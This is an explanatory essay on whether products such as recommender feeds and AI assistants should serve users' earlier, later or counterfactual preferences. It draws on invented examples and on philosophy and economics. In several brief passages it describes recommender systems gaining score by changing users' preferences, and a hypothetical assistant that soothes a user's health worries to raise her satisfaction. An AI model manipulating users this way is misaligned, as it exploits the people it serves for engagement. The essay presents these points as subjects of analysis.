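# Whose preferences should a product serve when using it changes what people want?

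## How using a product can change what people want

Preference change is a shift over time in a person's tastes, habits or values, and using a product can cause it. Economists and engineers usually judge a product by how well it satisfies its users' preferences. That test works well enough for a kettle, but it is harder to apply when using the product changes those preferences. A person may want different things after six months of use than they did at the start, and one design may not suit both sets of preferences. Schools, newspapers and cigarettes have long changed what people want, but the problem has become more pressing with recommender systems, software that selects and orders what each user sees, and with AI assistants, because both adapt to the individual user.

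Maya, an invented user, installs a short-video app to watch 20 minutes of cooking lessons a day. Six months later she watches 90 minutes a day, and only some of the clips are about cooking. The rest show pranks, house renovations and quarrels between strangers. When a friend asks how much she would choose to watch, she says 40 minutes a day. Tom, also invented, listened only to pop when he subscribed to a music app. Its recommendations moved gradually from film scores to arias. Tom now loves opera, buys tickets for it and is glad he came to love it.

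### Before, after, and without the product

Maya's pre-adoption preference is what she wanted when she was deciding whether to start: 20 minutes, all of it cooking. Her post-adoption preference is what she wants after a period of use, and it is harder to determine because she watches for 90 minutes but says she wants 40. Economists call a preference they infer from what someone does a revealed preference, and one they get by asking a stated preference. Both can mislead. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people do not always report their preferences honestly, and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. Inferring preferences from behaviour has a deeper problem, which the paper takes from a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. An observer cannot work out both what a person wants and how rationally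 she pursues it from behaviour alone, without adding normative assumptions. Maya's 90 minutes a day are equally consistent with her being rational and loving clips, or wanting 40 minutes and repeatedly overshooting.

A counterfactual preference is what a person would want at that later date had she never used the product. Suppose Maya moved in with a keen cook in the third month and would now want 30 minutes of lessons a day even without the app. Ten minutes of any increase would then have happened anyway. Induced preference change is change that would not have happened without the product, so it is the gap between her post-adoption and counterfactual preferences. Simply comparing her preferences before and after adoption can overstate or understate it. Nobody can observe a single person's counterfactual preferences, so researchers estimate them for groups by comparing people who used a product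 with similar people who did not.

Reflective endorsement is approval of one's own wants after informed and unhurried thought. Tom seems to have it. Maya's "40" is weaker evidence than it looks because it was a quick reply to a friend. After a quiet weekend, she might settle on 20, or on 60 with the renovations left in. Endorsement builds on second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting not to crave a feed. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea well known, and *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies it to recommender systems with the example of a lawyer who entered law to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to keep practicing, but she does not endorse that want and truly wants to paint.

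The common promise to serve users' "current preferences" is ambiguous. When Maya installs the app, the phrase refers to her wish for 20 minutes of cooking, but six months later it refers to whatever she wants by then. One designer might fix the app's target on the first day and another might update it nightly from her behaviour, and both could truthfully say they had built for her current preferences. With a target fixed on the first day, Tom would never have been played an aria.

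### What looks like a changed preference and may not be

Suppose Maya switches from half-hour cooking lessons to five-minute ones because she cannot follow a long video while she cooks. She still wants lessons she can cook along with, as she always did. Her choice changed because she learned which lessons those are.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether people's preferences changed because they learned something about a product. Hamilton and Thompson (2007), in *Is There a Substitute for Direct Experience?*, compared people who had read about a product with people who had used it. In one of their experiments on digital music players, participants chose between a player with more songs on it and one that was easier to use. Those who had only read about the product leaned towards the player with more songs, while those who had used it leaned towards the easier one. Thompson's doctoral dissertation,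 *Influencing Consumers' Preferences*, reports that consumers already understood before use that extra features make a product harder to use, but gave this less weight. The users' preference may therefore not come from learning how annoying a clumsy player is. Hamilton and Thompson attribute the shift to a more concrete way of thinking, because participants who first did an exercise that made them think concretely about how to reach a goal chose much as the users did, without having touched the player.

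Accounts conflict on what happened afterwards. The Smith School's *Direct and indirect product experiences* (2007), an account from Hamilton's own university, describes people who had used both players and mostly preferred the easy one. Two weeks later they read descriptions, chose again, and picked the player with more features. Hamilton said the team had "expected to find more evidence for learning". *Test-drive* (2007), a University of Chicago press release, reports that most participants in both groups preferred the easier player after two weeks. If the Smith School's version is right, the preference for ease depended on the situation, and was neither a lesson learned nor a lasting new taste. That version deserves somewhat more trust because it describes the procedure more fully and quotes the researcher's surprise, but this doesn't settle the conflict.

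People who have tried a product can still overestimate how well they know what they like. Hoch (2002), in *Product Experience Is Seductive*, argued that experience persuades consumers that they have learned more than they have, partly because much of that experience is ambiguous and they don't notice.

Inner conflict can also look like a change in what someone wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, from momentary urges through practical goals to long-term commitments and values. At eleven at night, Maya may want both to watch another clip and to be asleep. She may have had both wants before she ever saw the app, which only made one of them easier to act on. People also tend to plan to wait for the later of two rewards when both are far off, then take the earlier one when it arrives. Economists call this present bias, and it would produce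 Maya's 40 and her 90 without any change in taste. If the Maya of six months ago, in the same bed with the same phone, would also have gone on watching, the app did not create the want.

A product can also create a habit without creating a desire. Maya might open the app whenever she waits for a bus, feel little while she scrolls, and not miss it on the day she leaves her phone at home. Her behaviour has changed, but she does not want clips more than she used to. Franklin and colleagues define a preference more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking, and they count habits among the automatic processes. Their definition is useful in psychology but too broad for judging products, because a designer who treats every habit as a want will keep supplying something that the user could lose without noticing.

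### How use changes wants

Preferences can genuinely change in several ways, the simplest of which is exposure, since people rarely develop a taste for something they have never encountered. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a YouTube post, describes how the system recommended Tyler Oakley's videos to the daughter of the engineer who wrote it, because many viewers of a channel she already liked also watched him. She became such a fan that her parents took her to meet him. The recommendation may have created a new taste or served one she already had, and we would need to know her counterfactual preference to tell which.

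Choosing an option adds to the effect of exposure. Kanwal and Tran review many psychological experiments in which people who picked one option over another came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. The effect appears mostly where the original preference was weak or uncertain, as Tom's was for opera. Skill also matters. According to Franklin and colleagues, people on average prefer activities that come easily to them, so Tom has more reason to like opera as he learns to follow a plot in Italian. Repetition ties an activity to cues such as the bus stop or the sofa, and a habit that began without much feeling can turn into a craving once its absence starts to feel like a lack.

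Other people also influence what Maya wants. Her friends send her clips and expect her to have seen them, so keeping up with the feed becomes part of keeping up with her friends. She may also lose alternatives to the app. If she lets her evening class lapse, and the friend she used to phone now sends videos instead, she will want the app more, partly because she has fewer other things to want. Franklin and colleagues allow for this when they note that people's behaviour changes the surroundings that in turn shape their preferences. This kind of desire might fade if the class started again. Experiments are needed to show how strongly real feeds produce any of these effects.

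### How a feed ranks items

Companies keep their ranking systems secret, but the general design is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company posts, academic papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove forbidden items. A fast, rough algorithm then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 candidates. A more precise model scores each candidate for the user, and a final step adjusts the order, for instance to keep one author's posts from filling the screen.

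The scoring step matters most for Maya. Machine-learning models, trained on records of past behaviour, predict how likely she is to like, comment on or share each item and how long she will look at it (the "dwell time"). Measured use of this sort goes by the name of engagement. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Brown reproduces the simplified formula that Thorburn and colleagues give, in which Pr stands for probability:

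Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

The weights are illustrative. Real platforms use more terms, revise the weights often and sometimes set them separately for each user. The formula ends with penalties because, as Thorburn and colleagues stress, no real platform ranks by engagement alone. The following example applies the formula to a cooking lesson and a prank clip, using invented predictions for Maya. Dwell time is in minutes, and neither video carries any risk of fake accounts or bad news.

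| Term | Weight | Lesson: prediction | Lesson: points | Clip: prediction | Clip: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 2.40 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| Total | | | 2.36 | | 3.00 |

The clip outscores the lesson despite its penalty because Maya is more likely to share it. If she were no more likely to share the clip than the lesson, the clip would score 2.00, less than the lesson. The sum has no term for the 20 minutes of cooking she installed the app to get, or for the 40 minutes she says she would choose.

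Maya watches the clip at the top of her screen, and the app records that she watched it. Engineers include that record in the data when they next train the models. The predicted dwell time for such clips might then rise to 0.8 minutes, while the figure for lessons, which now sit lower down where she seldom reaches them, might fall to 0.4. The clip's score would rise to 3.80 and the lesson's would fall to 1.96, widening the clip's lead from 0.64 to 1.84. Watching the prank clips also helps to determine what similar users see, because a recommender predicts what one user will do largely from what similar users have done.

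This loop can run without any change in Maya's tastes, since she can only watch what the app shows her, but it can also work by changing them. Franklin and colleagues describe behaviour and preference as each causing the other, and warn of a runaway loop in which recommendations that follow a user's behaviour gradually change her preferences. A system that plans many steps ahead may even score higher by changing her preferences than by leaving them as they are. The records look much the same whether or not her tastes have changed. Brown illustrates this with a video that somebody watches for twelve seconds. The log shows the same twelve seconds whether he enjoys such videos and wants more, thinks the video a waste of time though it caught his eye, hated it, or wasn't watching at all because his spouse had started talking to him.

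### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Companies have long known that some measures of engagement mislead. YouTube at first ranked videos by popularity and later relied on clicks. By its own account, it learned in 2011 that a click did not mean a viewer had watched the video. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights, for example, might click through several videos of fans talking in their bedrooms before reaching the match. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* likened ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. The company changed its suggested videos in March 2012 to favour time watched, and later did the same for search.

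YouTube gave its reasons that August in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Ranking by views had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, often with a misleading or suggestive thumbnail. The new system favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, counting later views as well as the next one. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, and viewing time rose. The company described this as "less clicking, more watching". It took the extra viewing as a sign that people were happier, and added that it created more opportunities for revenue. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find both explanations in the literature, one about quality for the user and one about advertising income. They observe that the two are compatible, and YouTube's own statement supports this by giving both.

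Longer viewing is a poor sign of happiness in Maya's case, and YouTube came to a similar view. The 2021 post says that not all watch time is equal, and its author admits to spending late nights on random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and it trains a model to predict the ratings of viewers who don't answer. Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that clicks and viewing time still count alongside these surveys. A star rating can identify a clip that Maya regrets. But she rates one video at a time, after six months of use, so even an accurate rating doesn't show what she wanted when she installed the app or how long she would now choose to watch in a day.

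## The case for serving the preferences people had before

On one view, a product serves someone well to the extent that it satisfies the preferences she had before she started using it, whatever she has come to want since. Maya installed the app to watch 20 minutes of cooking a day, so it serves her badly if it gets her to watch for 90 minutes, even if she enjoys them.

The preferences people have before adopting a product can cover their future wants as well as their present ones, which complicates the view. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) described booking a hotel room when he knows he will want to watch a film that night. Normally he makes sure the room has a television, because he wants his later preference to govern. If he would rather not give in to it, he asks for a room without one. So he may make opposite requests even though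 he expects the same want. When Maya installed the app, she could have wanted 20 minutes with no temptation to watch more, or 20 minutes until she felt like something else, or she may never have thought about it.

### Consent and self-justification

The argument for the view runs as follows:

1. Maya consented to the app as the person she was on the day she installed it, and what she consented to was cooking lessons.
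2. A company that profits from changing what she wants cannot cite the change as its justification.
3. So her later approval cannot license the app that produced it.

The objection that Maya consents again every time she opens the app answers the first step only if the second step is wrong, because the app has already changed the person who is consenting.

An earlier version of that second step is well known in economics. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, wrote that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants". He compared economists who ignored this to a humanitarian who raises money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking pedestrians over with his car to keep the beds full. Galbraith concluded that manufactured wants are not very urgent. His example doesn't quite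 support that, since a pedestrian with a broken leg needs a bed as urgently as anyone. But the doctor can't use the full beds as evidence that he serves the town well.

Friedrich Hayek attacked the claim about urgency in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He argued that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest from what other people make and enjoy. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and literature is no less valuable for that. This is a good defence of Tom's opera, but it doesn't refute the narrower point about the doctor. Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought this impossible, because each producer's influence competes with that of other producers and of the consumer's neighbours. A feed that picks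 each clip for one user and learns from her response has more control than an advertiser had in 1961, though Maya's friends and rival apps also influence her.

Later approval can be weak evidence that an intervention was right, even when nobody profits, because the person who approves may no longer face what they objected to. Schelling recalled a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down, against his clear pleas, while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab bears no grudge afterwards. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because he would have thanked the sailors himself, but he came to doubt it: "my thanking you doesn't prove that you did right".

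Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that the company shouldn't rely on what Maya says now. It doesn't show that her wants on the first day are the right standard, just as a judge who throws out a bribed witness's testimony hasn't accepted the other side's case. Defenders of the view also need a reason to think that the earlier person has authority over the later one.

### The young Russian

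In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife's consent can revoke. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel bound to refuse, out of loyalty to the young man she married.

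This result is surprising because most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, you may refuse, but only because addiction clouds his judgement, and nothing clouds the Russian's. Having told his wife to ignore him doesn't justify her refusal either, since a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order can still call the attack off. So the wife may refuse only if the man now asking is in some sense not the man she promised. Parfit's theory allows for this, because he held that a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, which can weaken until it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self.

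Parfit calls such cases rare, and very few app users resemble the Russian. Maya's 20 minutes was a plan for her day, not an ideal essential to who she was, and she asked nobody for a promise. A closer match would be a vegetarian who tells a recipe app on the first day never to show her meat, whatever she asks for later, because she would not recognise herself as someone who ate it.

Even then, as Beck (1989) points out in *Parfit and the Russians*, if promises bind only the self who makes them, the young Russian had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. His wife has also had some twenty years to change, so she may no longer be the self who promised. Beck allows that these changes are matters of degree, which means the wife is partly bound and the husband partly entitled to release her, and he thinks we can only guess which outweighs the other. The same problem arises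 for Maya. She can withdraw whatever she asked for on the first day if she is still the same person after six months, and if she is not, she was deciding how somebody else would spend their evenings.

### Whether old wants still count

Parfit also asked whether people have any reason to satisfy desires they no longer have. Some desires apply only while we still have them. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises, for example, may want to only if he still feels like it then. Parfit thought this was true of many desires that we hope to get satisfaction from, and these must include most desires for entertainment. Tom wanted pop because he enjoyed it, and he probably wouldn't have wanted to keep hearing it once he preferred something else.

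Other desires do not depend on our continuing to have them. Parfit imagines contributing for fifty years to a fund to save Venice, and wanting the city saved even if he later stops caring about it. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring. If he has changed his mind about what is worth wanting, Parfit thinks he can rationally ignore the old desire, unless he regards the change as a corruption. If he has merely lost interest, like the man in another example who once wanted above all to be a poet, most of us would still find it hard to believe that the old desire gives him a reason to act. The philosopher H. E. Baber disagrees, and holds that fulfilling such past desires adds to a person's well-being. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford talk, argues that those who equate well-being with fulfilled desires must reject Baber's view.

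Parfit's treatment of an example from Thomas Nagel seems to give more support to a person's earlier preferences, but only while the person still holds them. A young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Parfit argues that he need not give those future values equal weight, since he now thinks them worthless. This gives someone deciding today whether to install an app a good reason to guard against changes it might make to her values. But in twenty years the same reasoning will support the man's preference for security and status, so it gives a designer considering the man at both ages no reason to favor his younger self.

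### Ulysses and the mast

People who bind themselves in advance offer a better model. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and the sailors were right not to untie him when he begged. Schelling lists everyday examples, such as putting the alarm clock across the room or not keeping a television in the house. In each case, someone acts now to block a desire they expect to have later. Schelling thought people behave as if two selves took turns in command.

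A bystander then has to decide which self to help. Schelling reports a test proposed by Jon Elster, who wrote *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Typically one self plans ahead and arranges to constrain the other, who thinks only about the current episode, and Elster took this as a reason to treat the planner as authentic. Schelling was less confident that he could judge fairly. He noticed that he wrote about getting up in the morning only when he was awake, so the self who might prefer to stay in bed had no say.

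Elster's test partly fits Maya's case. At noon she might leave her charger in the kitchen so that she won't watch in bed, but at eleven at night she makes no plans against her noon self, so we should side with the noon self. But that self has now used the app for six months and wants 40 minutes, not 20. Her authority comes from planning, and coming first would not add to it. Schelling's selves also alternate, so the drunk man will be sober tomorrow and his friends will have to explain themselves to him, whereas the Maya who had never seen the app will not return to ask for an explanation.

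A person's earlier preferences have real authority when she foresaw the later want, gave instructions against it, and had reason to expect that her judgement would fail when it came. Ulysses met these conditions when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. Someone who ticked "cooking" on a sign-up screen met none of them, and her choice doesn't gain the same authority just because it came first.

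Even a clear instruction has limits, because the law enforces a promise only if it is made to another person. As Schelling puts it, "One may not contract with himself". A guest at a weight-loss camp also cannot legally bind the management to keep him there once he asks to leave. Schelling thought the law might do more to help people bind themselves, but he didn't assume this would be good, because they might find a programme boring and regret committing to it. An app's time limit is even less binding if the user can switch it off.

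### Ignorance, changes of mind and childhood

People often know little about a product before they use it. Steve Jobs said in 1998 that "people don't know what they want until you show it to them". The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* sets this remark against Galbraith. Defenders of serving earlier preferences can reply that we should ask what the earlier person would have wanted if she had known the facts. That works for facts a description can convey, for example that five-minute lessons are easier to cook along with. It works less well for Tom, because no description could have told him what loving opera is like. Philosophers discuss this difficulty as the problem of transformative experience.

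People are also entitled to change their minds. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that always refused would leave her no way to change her mind, and training a system on people's initial preferences can produce this kind of lock-in. We also can't assume that later judgement is generally worse. Parfit doesn't think that people in general are more likely to lose wisdom than to gain it, though he remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections of their own poems in successive editions.

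The defenders' best reply is that Alice may change her own mind, but nobody else may change it for her and then benefit from the change. If she has read about nutrition and decided that she was too strict, the assistant should order the food. In one version of the story, though, the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. Her request is then a poor reason to ignore what she first asked for. This reply makes the test depend on how a want arose and not only on when, so a want that Alice formed after she started using the assistant now counts if the assistant didn't help form it.

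Serving earlier preferences is harder when the user is a child. A girl who gets a tablet at three has no settled preferences about video, and if she still uses the same service at thirty, it would be absurd to hold the company to what she liked at three. Her parents can decide for her, but they would be judging what is good for her, because she has no earlier wants for them to report. Schools make the same kind of judgment. Hayek observed that public education tries to instil a taste for literature in the young, and asked whether this was reprehensible. If it isn't, the reason must be the value of literature or the way schools teach it, because many pupils never asked to be taught it.

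### What the user would have wanted anyway

Defenders can instead judge a product by its user's counterfactual preferences, meaning what she would want today had she never used it. Carroll and colleagues describe a version for AI systems, which scores each action by the preferences the person would probably have had at that moment if the system had done nothing. A company still cannot justify its product by a change the product caused, because the product had no part in forming the preferences used to judge it. The standard also lets people's preferences develop for other reasons. When Maya moves in with the keen cook, the standard rises from 20 minutes of lessons to 30, and Alice can become less strict by reading.

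Carroll and colleagues also note that such a system gives up on helping people to improve their preferences beyond what would have happened without it, though that may be the main purpose of an AI tutor or therapist. The preferences people would have had without the system may not be good, either. If Maya had never installed this app, she might have installed a rival and come to want two hours of pranks a day, and by that standard her 90 minutes would look modest. For the girl with the tablet, the standard depends on whether we imagine that she alone goes without one or that her classmates do too, since she would probably grow up wanting different things in each case. And because these preferences can be estimated only for groups, a company could not check whether it had met the standard for any one user.

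### Maya and Tom

On this view, the app should have kept Maya to about 20 minutes of cooking a day, or 30 on the counterfactual version, and her 90 minutes are a failure either way. It seems right to call the 90 minutes a failure, but harsh to disregard the 40 minutes she says she would choose only because she arrived at that figure after six months of use.

Tom had no wish to hear opera when he subscribed, and without the app he would presumably have none now, so the app has failed him on both versions of the view. His delight in opera cannot count in the app's favour, because the company that produced that delight also collects his subscription fee. A defender might reply that his wish for pop simply lapsed, like the wish for a moonlit swim. That would remove an objection to playing him arias, but he would still have had no earlier preference for them, and Maya's wish for cooking lessons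 could lapse in the same way.

So the defender must either count Tom's love of opera as a failure of the product or add another principle. She could suppose that Tom signed up hoping to acquire new tastes, but that would cover only the users who had that hope. She could borrow Parfit's exception and accept every change that is not a corruption, but then she would need a way to tell corruption from education, and the preferences Tom had on his first day don't provide one.

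## The case for serving the preferences people have after

The opposite view judges a product by what its users want after they have used it for a while, so Tom's love of opera counts in the app's favour. Its defenders argue that when earlier and later preferences conflict, the later ones should decide, because the later person lives with the result. The Tom who will listen to the app this evening loves opera, even though he subscribed for pop.

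A product can still do badly when judged by the preferences people have after using it. Cigarettes do, because many long-time smokers wish they had never started.

### Knowledge, new tastes and standing

The later person usually knows more. When Maya installed the app, she had to guess what an evening of clips would be like. After six months she knows, which gives her later judgement some authority, though, as Hoch warned, less than she may think. She still doesn't know what six months of evening classes would have been like instead, so she is a better judge of whether the clips are fun than of whether they were worth the time.

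A second argument is that if we had counted only the tastes people already had, we would have rejected many things they now value. Coffee tastes bitter to most people the first time, and a good deal of music annoyed its first audiences. This is a strong reason to count some new tastes, but not necessarily all of them, since some people also acquired a taste for slot machines.

The third argument is that no one has the standing to overrule a satisfied user. The economists Stigler and Becker describe a common view that tastes are "the unchallengeable axioms of a man's behavior". On this view, we can criticise someone for satisfying his desires inefficiently, but we have to take the desires as given. An outsider would have no grounds for telling Tom that he shouldn't love opera because he didn't a year ago. The same would hold for the people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot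 model they had grown attached to. Stigler and Becker themselves preferred to think that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. If they are right, the app may only have shown Tom another way to satisfy the same basic tastes, and serving his current preferences wouldn't mean overruling his earlier ones.

The argument from standing is a strong reason not to take opera away from Tom, but a weaker defense of the company. A critic can accept that Tom should keep his opera and still ask whether the company should have set out to change his taste. Tom did not yet love opera when the company made that decision, so it could not have consulted the preferences he has now.

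### Sugden's opportunity criterion

The economist Robert Sugden respects people's choices without favouring the later self or the earlier one. *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) starts from evidence that people's preferences are often unstable or incoherent, which may leave economists with no fixed set of preferences to satisfy. Sugden proposes to judge an economy by the opportunities it gives people, and he counts more options as better for a person than fewer, whatever that person then chooses. To apply this over time, he imagines someone who takes responsibility for all his choices, past and future, whether or not they fit what he wants now. Such a person accepts last year's purchases as his own and doesn't ask anyone to protect him from those he will make next year.

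Suppose Maya pays $2 on Monday to remove pranks from her feed and another $2 on Friday to bring them back. She ends up with the same feed and $4 less. Each payment got her what she wanted that day, but most people would suspect something had gone wrong. By Sugden's criterion, she has no complaint, because she was free to keep her money and both decisions were hers.

Counting later satisfaction can give quite different results from counting opportunities. If a company halves its catalogue and its users come to love what remains, their satisfaction may rise although their opportunities have shrunk. Satisfaction may also fall as opportunities grow, for example if the company doubles the catalogue and users spend their evenings on things they regret. Sugden's criterion also gives the later Maya no priority, since an option matters as much on her first day as six months later.

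Ulysses is a hard case for Sugden because the rope helped him by taking an option away. Feeds are another hard case. Maya can search the app for any of millions of videos, but she usually sees one clip, with the next about to start. We could count her options as millions or as two, to keep watching or to stop, and Sugden's criterion gives a clear answer only after we decide which count to use.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

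People often let the approval they expect to feel later guide what they do now. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. (Being glad here means preferring what happened to the alternative, not necessarily feeling happy.) Her reasoning looks good, but a fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that if she conceives a child now, she will love it and be glad she did, so she should conceive now. Harman assumes that the girl should wait.

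Harman thinks the young mother's gladness would be entirely reasonable. A mother can admit that things would have gone better if she had waited, and still prefer that this child exists. But Harman rejects a principle called Reflection for Desires, which says that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, and you don't expect to be worse informed or a worse judge of value by then, you should have that preference already. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because whether a belief is correct depends on what is true, and that stays the same. What it is reasonable to prefer, however, changes as we come to love particular people and as our characters change. The girl has no child yet, so she doesn't have the reason that her later self will have.

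A simpler problem with the girl's reasoning is that she would be glad either way. If she waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad that she waited. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong with the reasoning, but thinks it doesn't explain enough. When we would be glad of either choice, we tend to conclude that both are reasonable, but conceiving at fourteen is not. Comparing how glad she would be of each choice doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off, yet Mary would be more intensely glad to have had that child than she would ever be to have decided against it.

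Harman's example closest to a product that changes its users is joining the Army Reserves. Someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority knows that joining would make her tougher and more respectful, and that she would come to value these changes. So she would be glad she had joined. Harman thinks this isn't a good argument for joining, although she admits the fault is harder to see here than in the girl's case.

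Later gladness is still some evidence that a choice was right. Harman would be glad she worked on the paper because it really was the better choice, which is also why she should do it. Because being glad of a choice and its being the better one usually go together, she treats expected gladness as a reason to believe that a choice is right. That reason may be defeated if the gladness would be unreasonable, based on misleading evidence, or due to attachment to someone or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. This last possibility matters most for products that change people. Tom may find it hard to identify with a version of himself who cares only for pop, and he would find it just as hard even if opera had done nothing for him.

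Prospective users who ask existing ones for advice face the same difficulty. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that even if a woman couldn't imagine motherhood beforehand, she could choose rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. Harman discusses an objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. Tom's enthusiastic review of the music app may be unreliable for a similar reason.

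### Bad beforehand and good afterwards

Harman's account allows that a person may have had good reason to avoid forming a preference that she now has good reason to satisfy. Rosa Terlazzo, another philosopher, makes a related claim about well-being in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017). An adaptive preference is one that a person forms in response to limited options, like that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person when judged from before she acquires it and good for her when judged from afterwards. Once an experience has transformed her, the things she has come to want may be better for her than the things she would otherwise have wanted, though a different experience might have been better for her earlier self.

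Suppose Maya's evening class closes, and over the next year she comes to prefer her evenings with the app. Before the change, keeping the class would have been better for her. But if the class reopened now and her friends pressed her to go back, she might be miserable there, because she has lost interest in it and her new pleasures are at home. Terlazzo's two judgements are consistent because they answer different questions. The first is whether to bring about the change, and the second is how to treat Maya now that it has happened. The case for relying on later preferences is much stronger for the second question than for the first. A designer faces both questions, since the app has new users and old ones.

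### When a technology changes the values used to judge it

The same problem can affect a whole society. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about controlling new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time people know, it is so widespread that changing it is difficult and expensive.

In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek describe a version of the dilemma that concerns values. When people first assess a technology, they know their values but not its effects. By the time they know its effects, the technology may have changed those values. Their example is Google Glass, glasses with a small display and a camera, which Google released to early users in 2013. Kudina and Verbeek studied online comments about Glass and found people working out what privacy meant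 when a stranger's glasses might be recording. They conclude that studying such discussions early can reveal how a value is beginning to shift, while there is still time to act.

Google withdrew the consumer version of Glass in 2015, so nobody learned how a decade of face-mounted cameras would have changed people's ideas of privacy. If people had come to expect less privacy and approved of Glass for that reason, Glass would have caused part of their approval. The later public would have known more about living with cameras but might have forgotten life without them. So we can't assume that either the earlier or the later public is the better judge, and asking more people doesn't help if the technology has changed them all.

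### Advertising judged by old tastes and new

When an advertisement changes what people want, economists face a similar choice between judging the result by people's old tastes or their new ones. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, avoided this choice by arguing that in many realistic circumstances, companies advertise too much by either standard, even if the extra profits count as a benefit to society.

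The following invented example shows how the argument works. A music app has no competitors, and serving one more subscriber costs it nothing. It has 1,000 subscribers who pay $10 a month. It then spends another $201 a month on advertising, which makes people want the app slightly more, so that it can charge $10.10 and still have 1,010 subscribers. (The figures assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.)

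1. Revenue rises from $10,000 to $10,201, which just covers the advertising. A company that maximises profit will keep adding advertising until it reaches roughly this point.
2. The first 1,000 subscriptions now cost ten cents more each, so subscribers lose $100 to the company.
3. The ten extra subscriptions cost $10.10 each. By the old tastes they are worth $9.95 on average, so their buyers lose $1.50 in total. By the new tastes they are worth $10.15, so their buyers gain 50 cents.
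4. Subscribers therefore lose $101.50 by the old tastes and $99.50 by the new ones. The company's profit hasn't changed, so society as a whole has lost by both standards.

The loss in the second step is the same whether we use old or new tastes. The choice affects only how we evaluate the third step, and the difference is tiny when the increase in advertising is small.

The argument holds only if we judge the situations before and after the advertising by the same tastes, whichever tastes we choose. The advertising must also raise the price, since otherwise the loss in the second step disappears. Studies of real markets differ on how often advertising raises prices. A free feed has no price to raise, unless we count the time its users spend watching advertisements.

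Fisher and McGowan (1979), in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on the paper, replied that consumers may get something real out of the change in taste, such as the prestige of having a product that other people have seen advertised. This could reverse the result. In the example, the advertising makes each of the first 1,000 subscriptions worth 20 cents more to its buyer. If these people really are better off by that amount, they have gained $200, and subscribers as a whole come out $100.50 ahead. The company would then be advertising too little. Dixit and Norman acknowledged that their method leaves this gain out. To include it, we have to compare how well off people are with their new tastes and with their old ones. We can't judge that from what they are willing to pay, because people will pay more both for something they have come to enjoy more and for something they have begun to crave.

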